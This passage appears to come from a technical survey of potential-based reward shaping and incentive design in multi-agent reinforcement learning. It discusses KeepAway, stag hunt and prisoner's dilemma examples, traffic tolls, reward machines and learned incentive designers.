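In simulated soccer, researchers had already seen shaping change the final result as well as the speed of learning. In KeepAway, a team of keepers tries to hold on to the ball while a team of takers tries to win it. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, presented the three-against-two version as the first use of potential-based shaping in a complex multi-agent system. Their longer study, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, compared three kinds of bonus, some encouraging players to keep a minimum distance from their teammates and others encouraging them to take on specific roles.

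Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brings this work together. In one task, three learning keepers faced two hand-coded takers. In the reverse task, TakeAway, two to four learning takers faced a team of hand-coded keepers with one more player. Devlin concludes that shaping can shorten learning and improve a group's final performance. But only one side learned at a time, so the tests don't show how well a shaped team would do against opponents who adapt to it.

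One way to find good potentials is to derive them from plans, as Devlin and Kudenko did in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016). Two agents had to collect six flags spread over seven rooms and then reach an exit. When both had arrived, each received 100 for every flag the pair had collected, and discounting made slower episodes worth less. The potential rose with each step of an agent's plan, up to 600.

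In one version, a central planner divided the flags between the agents. In the other, each agent planned as if it were alone, so both plans included all six flags. In 30 runs, agents with either kind of plan did better in the end than agents without bonuses. Those with coordinated plans did best and consistently found all the flags. With conflicting plans, the pair still got all six flags, but later, and typically one agent collected them all while the other walked straight to the exit.

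This division of labour may well be an equilibrium, since an agent gains little by fetching flags that its partner will collect anyway. Devlin and Kudenko tried to move the agents away from it by starting all their estimates at 600 instead of 0. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this has the same effect as adding 600 to the potential of every non-final state. The agents explored more, and pairs with conflicting plans sometimes learned to share the work, though the improvement for these pairs fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). The extra exploration also slowed training so much that the researchers completed only one run with twelve flags.

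Conflicting plans did less damage in the twelve-flag version with a third agent. The third agent started between the other two, so for more of the flags it was clear which agent should take them, and the three usually found a reasonable way to divide them.

The researchers also tried making the agents compete for rewards, which is not a neutral change. The idle agent started collecting flags, but the pair no longer found all six.

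### Bonuses based on what the others achieve

In a large team, a shared reward tells each agent little about its own contribution. A difference reward addresses this by subtracting what the team would have achieved without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G is the team's reward, z is what all the agents do and z₋ᵢ is the same without agent i. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined this idea with potentials in two ways. The first method, CaP, keeps the team reward and uses G(z₋ᵢ) as the state potential, so nobody has to design one by hand. The other, DRiP, gives each agent its difference reward plus a hand-designed potential-based bonus.

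CaP is neutral because its bonuses cancel over an episode. Difference rewards are harder to classify. In a one-shot game, they pass the no-influence test because the term they subtract, G(z₋ᵢ), depends only on the others' actions. Over several steps, an agent could steer the others into states where they achieve less without it, and Devlin and colleagues warn that the equilibria can change. But in their experiments, each agent chose its moves based only on its own position. If the others' policies are fixed, an agent can't affect G(z₋ᵢ) when the others can't see it and it doesn't get in their way, so the difference rewards were probably neutral in those experiments too.

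In the first task, 100 agents spread out over five sections of a beach. A section with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at seven visitors. Putting 20 agents in each section gives a total of 5.7. The best arrangement puts seven in each of four sections and the other 72 in the fifth, which is then worth almost nothing, for a total of 10.3. The researchers assigned agents to sections in nearly these proportions and gave each agent a high potential for its assigned section.

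In the one-step version, DRiP with this strong hint settled 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone, over 30 runs. CaP did better than the team reward alone but worse than the team reward with the hand-designed potential. When the agents had five steps instead of one, adding the hand-designed potential to the team reward improved results much less, and CaP overtook it. A different potential, which drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections, lowered the final performance of both the team reward and DRiP.

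In the second task, four agents explored a grid to observe four points, one of them five times as valuable as the others. The potential only encouraged them to move away from the centre, where they started. On the larger 100 × 100 grid, DRiP agents earned 196% more than agents with difference rewards alone. So a vague hint can be enough when the main difficulty is getting agents to explore.

These results are more than a decade old, and most come from small games and learners that store their estimates in tables. In Abboud and Gal's pathfinding test with neural networks, the potential-based bonus helped teams of 32 agents much less than teams of 8.

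### Removing the worse equilibrium

A designer who knows which equilibrium is best can use bonuses to steer agents toward it, as well as to encourage exploration. In the stag hunt, suppose the designer promises one hunter a bonus of 3.5 for hunting stag if the partner hunts hare. That hunter now gets 4 for hunting stag with the partner, 3.5 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare, so it always does best to hunt stag. The partner gets no bonus, but its best response is now to hunt stag too.

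The bonus isn't neutral, because it removes two of the three equilibria and leaves only the stag pair, which was already an equilibrium of the original game. As long as both hunters choose stag, neither receives the bonus.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also steer a whole team through one agent. They give that agent a second goal that doesn't conflict with the team's task, and rely on the other agents to adapt. A small additional network processes the agent's observations and a measure of how well the agent is meeting the second goal, then passes the result to the agent's learning algorithm.

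They tested this on a navigation task and on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Good Hanabi players rely on shared conventions, and the second goal was to follow one called "5 Save". Over five runs, the second goal was met more reliably when one agent was guided than when all of them were, while performance on the main task was about the same. A plain bonus for the second goal, without the additional network, also taught the agent to follow the convention, but the team did worse at its main task.

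Liu and colleagues take the agents' adherence to the convention as strong evidence that they reached the preferred equilibrium. This adherence shows that the intervention changed the agents' behaviour, but showing that they reached an equilibrium also requires checking that no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. One way to check is to train a new best response for each agent while keeping the other agents' policies fixed.

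### What no neutral bonus can do

The stag hunt has a good equilibrium to find, but the only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. A neutral bonus does not change this, so it cannot make cooperation stable. The players may cooperate for a while as they explore, but each could always gain by defecting.

With the earlier payoffs, a bonus of less than 1 for cooperating is neutral, because defecting is still better. If the bonus is more than 1, cooperating is better, and mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. A bonus large enough to make the agents cooperate is therefore too large to be neutral.

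The designer could also fine defectors. A fine of 1.5 lowers the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 1.5, below the 2 for cooperating. Defecting against a defector now earns −0.5, compared with 0 for cooperating. Mutual cooperation is again the only equilibrium, and nobody pays the fine when both players cooperate. A bonus of the same size for cooperating would cost the designer 3 every time both players cooperated.

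The outcome can differ, though, if the players meet repeatedly, remember earlier rounds and discount later rewards by 0.9 per round. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while defecting is worth 3 now and 1 in every later round, a discounted total of 12. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium even without a bonus, as is mutual defection, and a neutral bonus might help the agents reach cooperation. As Devlin and Kudenko recount, Babes and Littman showed in 2008 that an agent with a potential-based bonus could lead one without a bonus to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

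### Finding incentives by simulation

If the outcome a designer wants isn't an equilibrium, the designer has to change the incentives. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) search for suitable changes by simulation. A program proposes a set of bonuses or charges, simulated agents learn until they settle, and the program scores the result. It then uses Bayesian optimisation to estimate from the scores so far which bonuses or charges are worth trying next.

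One experiment used a traffic network with 8 junctions and 13 roads, based on part of London. Drivers who each minimised their own travel time crowded onto the same roads. After 150 rounds of search, the program had found three roads to toll, and total travel costs fell considerably. In another experiment, the program steered 2,000 agents, which could represent taxi drivers, towards a chosen distribution over an area.

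Mguni and colleagues assume the game has a game potential, and argue that it still has one after any bonus of the kind they consider. This is true if every agent receives the same bonus, but not in general. For example, if all payoffs are 0, any constant is a game potential, but adding the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors as bonuses produces a game that has no game potential.

They also propose a neutral version, in which the program would search only among bonuses that preserve the equilibria and choose the one that leads learners to the best equilibrium. This would address the main weakness of potential-based shaping, since the program would test each potential on the learners before recommending it. But neither experiment uses this version, and the condition they state for it is too weak, since it requires only that all the agents' bonuses add up to a constant.

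Transfers that add up to zero across agents can still change the equilibrium. For example, if a lone defector in a prisoner's dilemma must give the cooperator 1.5, the defector gets 1.5 instead of 3 and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. To be sure of preserving the equilibria, the designer must keep each agent's total bonus constant, as potential-based shaping does.

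### Installing a chosen equilibrium

In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) start from the equilibrium the designer wants and calculate the smallest reward changes that make it the only one. Their method covers two-player zero-sum games with a fixed number of steps. It solves an optimisation problem under the constraint that no player can gain by deviating, then adds a tiny random change to rule out other equilibria.

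A solution exists only if, in every state, both players' target policies randomise over the same number of actions. The game's value must also lie within the range the permitted rewards allow.

One example is a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors. In its only equilibrium, players choose three of the actions with probability 1/9 each and the other two with probability 1/3 each, which is hard for people to work out. The method raises the stakes between two of the actions from 1 to 3, which makes playing all five actions with equal probability the only equilibrium.

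If the target policies don't randomise, the designer may not have to give any bonus once the players reach them, because making the alternatives worse is enough. The fine for defectors works in the same way, although the method doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, which isn't a zero-sum game.

Independent learners can keep circling a randomised equilibrium without settling on it, even when it is the only one. For these learners, Wu and colleagues are optimistic in saying that players will inevitably find the target if it is the only equilibrium.

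Sometimes the right reward depends on what happened earlier. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) uses reward machines, which are small programs with finite memory that track the course of a game and reward the players based on it. For example, a reward machine could reward a robot for a delivery only if the robot came through the left corridor, which a reward attached only to the destination couldn't do.

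Najib and Perelli limit how much reward a reward machine can give at each step and subtract that reward from the designer's own payoff. They then ask whether the machine can improve the best equilibrium for the designer by a given amount, and whether it can improve the worst one. Improving the worst one is the safer goal for a designer who can't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. Both problems are NP-hard or coNP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. The work is theoretical and doesn't test whether learning agents would respond as intended.

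### A designer trained on approximate equilibria

Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train one neural network to design incentives for a whole class of one-shot games. The network takes a description of a game as input and outputs payments or taxes. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts how the players will respond. Because both are neural networks, they can calculate how a small change in the incentives would affect the predicted outcome, and use the result to adjust the first network.

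The second network predicts correlated equilibria or a coarse version of them, in which players must decide whether to obey the mediator before they hear their instructions. These are easier to work with than Nash equilibria because a simple rule, here choosing the most random one, selects a single equilibrium in each game.

In one task, an employer can't see who did the work on a joint project and offers payments that depend on its result. In another, taxes encourage users to spread their jobs over several machines, so the busiest machine finishes sooner. The table shows how often the proposed incentives did no harm by the designer's measure. In the last column, an equilibrium from an exact solver replaces the second network's prediction.

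| Task and type of equilibrium | Harmless or better, as predicted | Harmless or better, exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, correlated | 79% | 52% |
| Payments, coarse correlated | 83% | 75% |
| Taxes, correlated | 88% | 57% |
| Taxes, coarse correlated | 99% | 84% |

The average effect was still positive in every row, but with correlated equilibria the incentives made the outcome worse in nearly half the games. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the first network may have learned to exploit errors in the second. They propose training the second network further on the games the first one produces.

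### Repairing the game or leaving it alone

A neutral bonus limits the damage a designer's mistake can do. If the potentials are badly chosen, the agents may learn slowly or reach a poor equilibrium, but any equilibrium they reach is also an equilibrium of the original game. This is useful when the environment's rewards describe the task well and the designer's hints are guesswork.

Leaving the equilibria unchanged is a drawback if the original incentives are the problem. Drivers who crowd onto the same roads may already be in equilibrium, and a bonus that leaves the equilibria unchanged can't make them spread out unless there is already another equilibrium in which they do. A toll can spread them out without one because it can change the equilibria.

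Someone has to decide what counts as an improvement. Two sellers who could each gain by undercutting the other are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a designer who makes "cooperation" stable helps them keep prices high. The sellers' payoffs rise, but their customers, who aren't players in the game, pay more. Wu and colleagues point out that a malicious designer could use their method to favour one player, and might prefer a randomised equilibrium because players are less likely to notice the manipulation.

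A designer can often check whether a change of incentives is necessary. The designer fixes the desired joint policy, then retrains one agent at a time on the environment's rewards alone while the others keep following that policy. If an agent finds a way to increase its return, the joint policy isn't an equilibrium, and no neutral bonus will make it one. If none does, even after thorough training, the joint policy is probably already an equilibrium, and better potentials may be enough to lead the agents to it.
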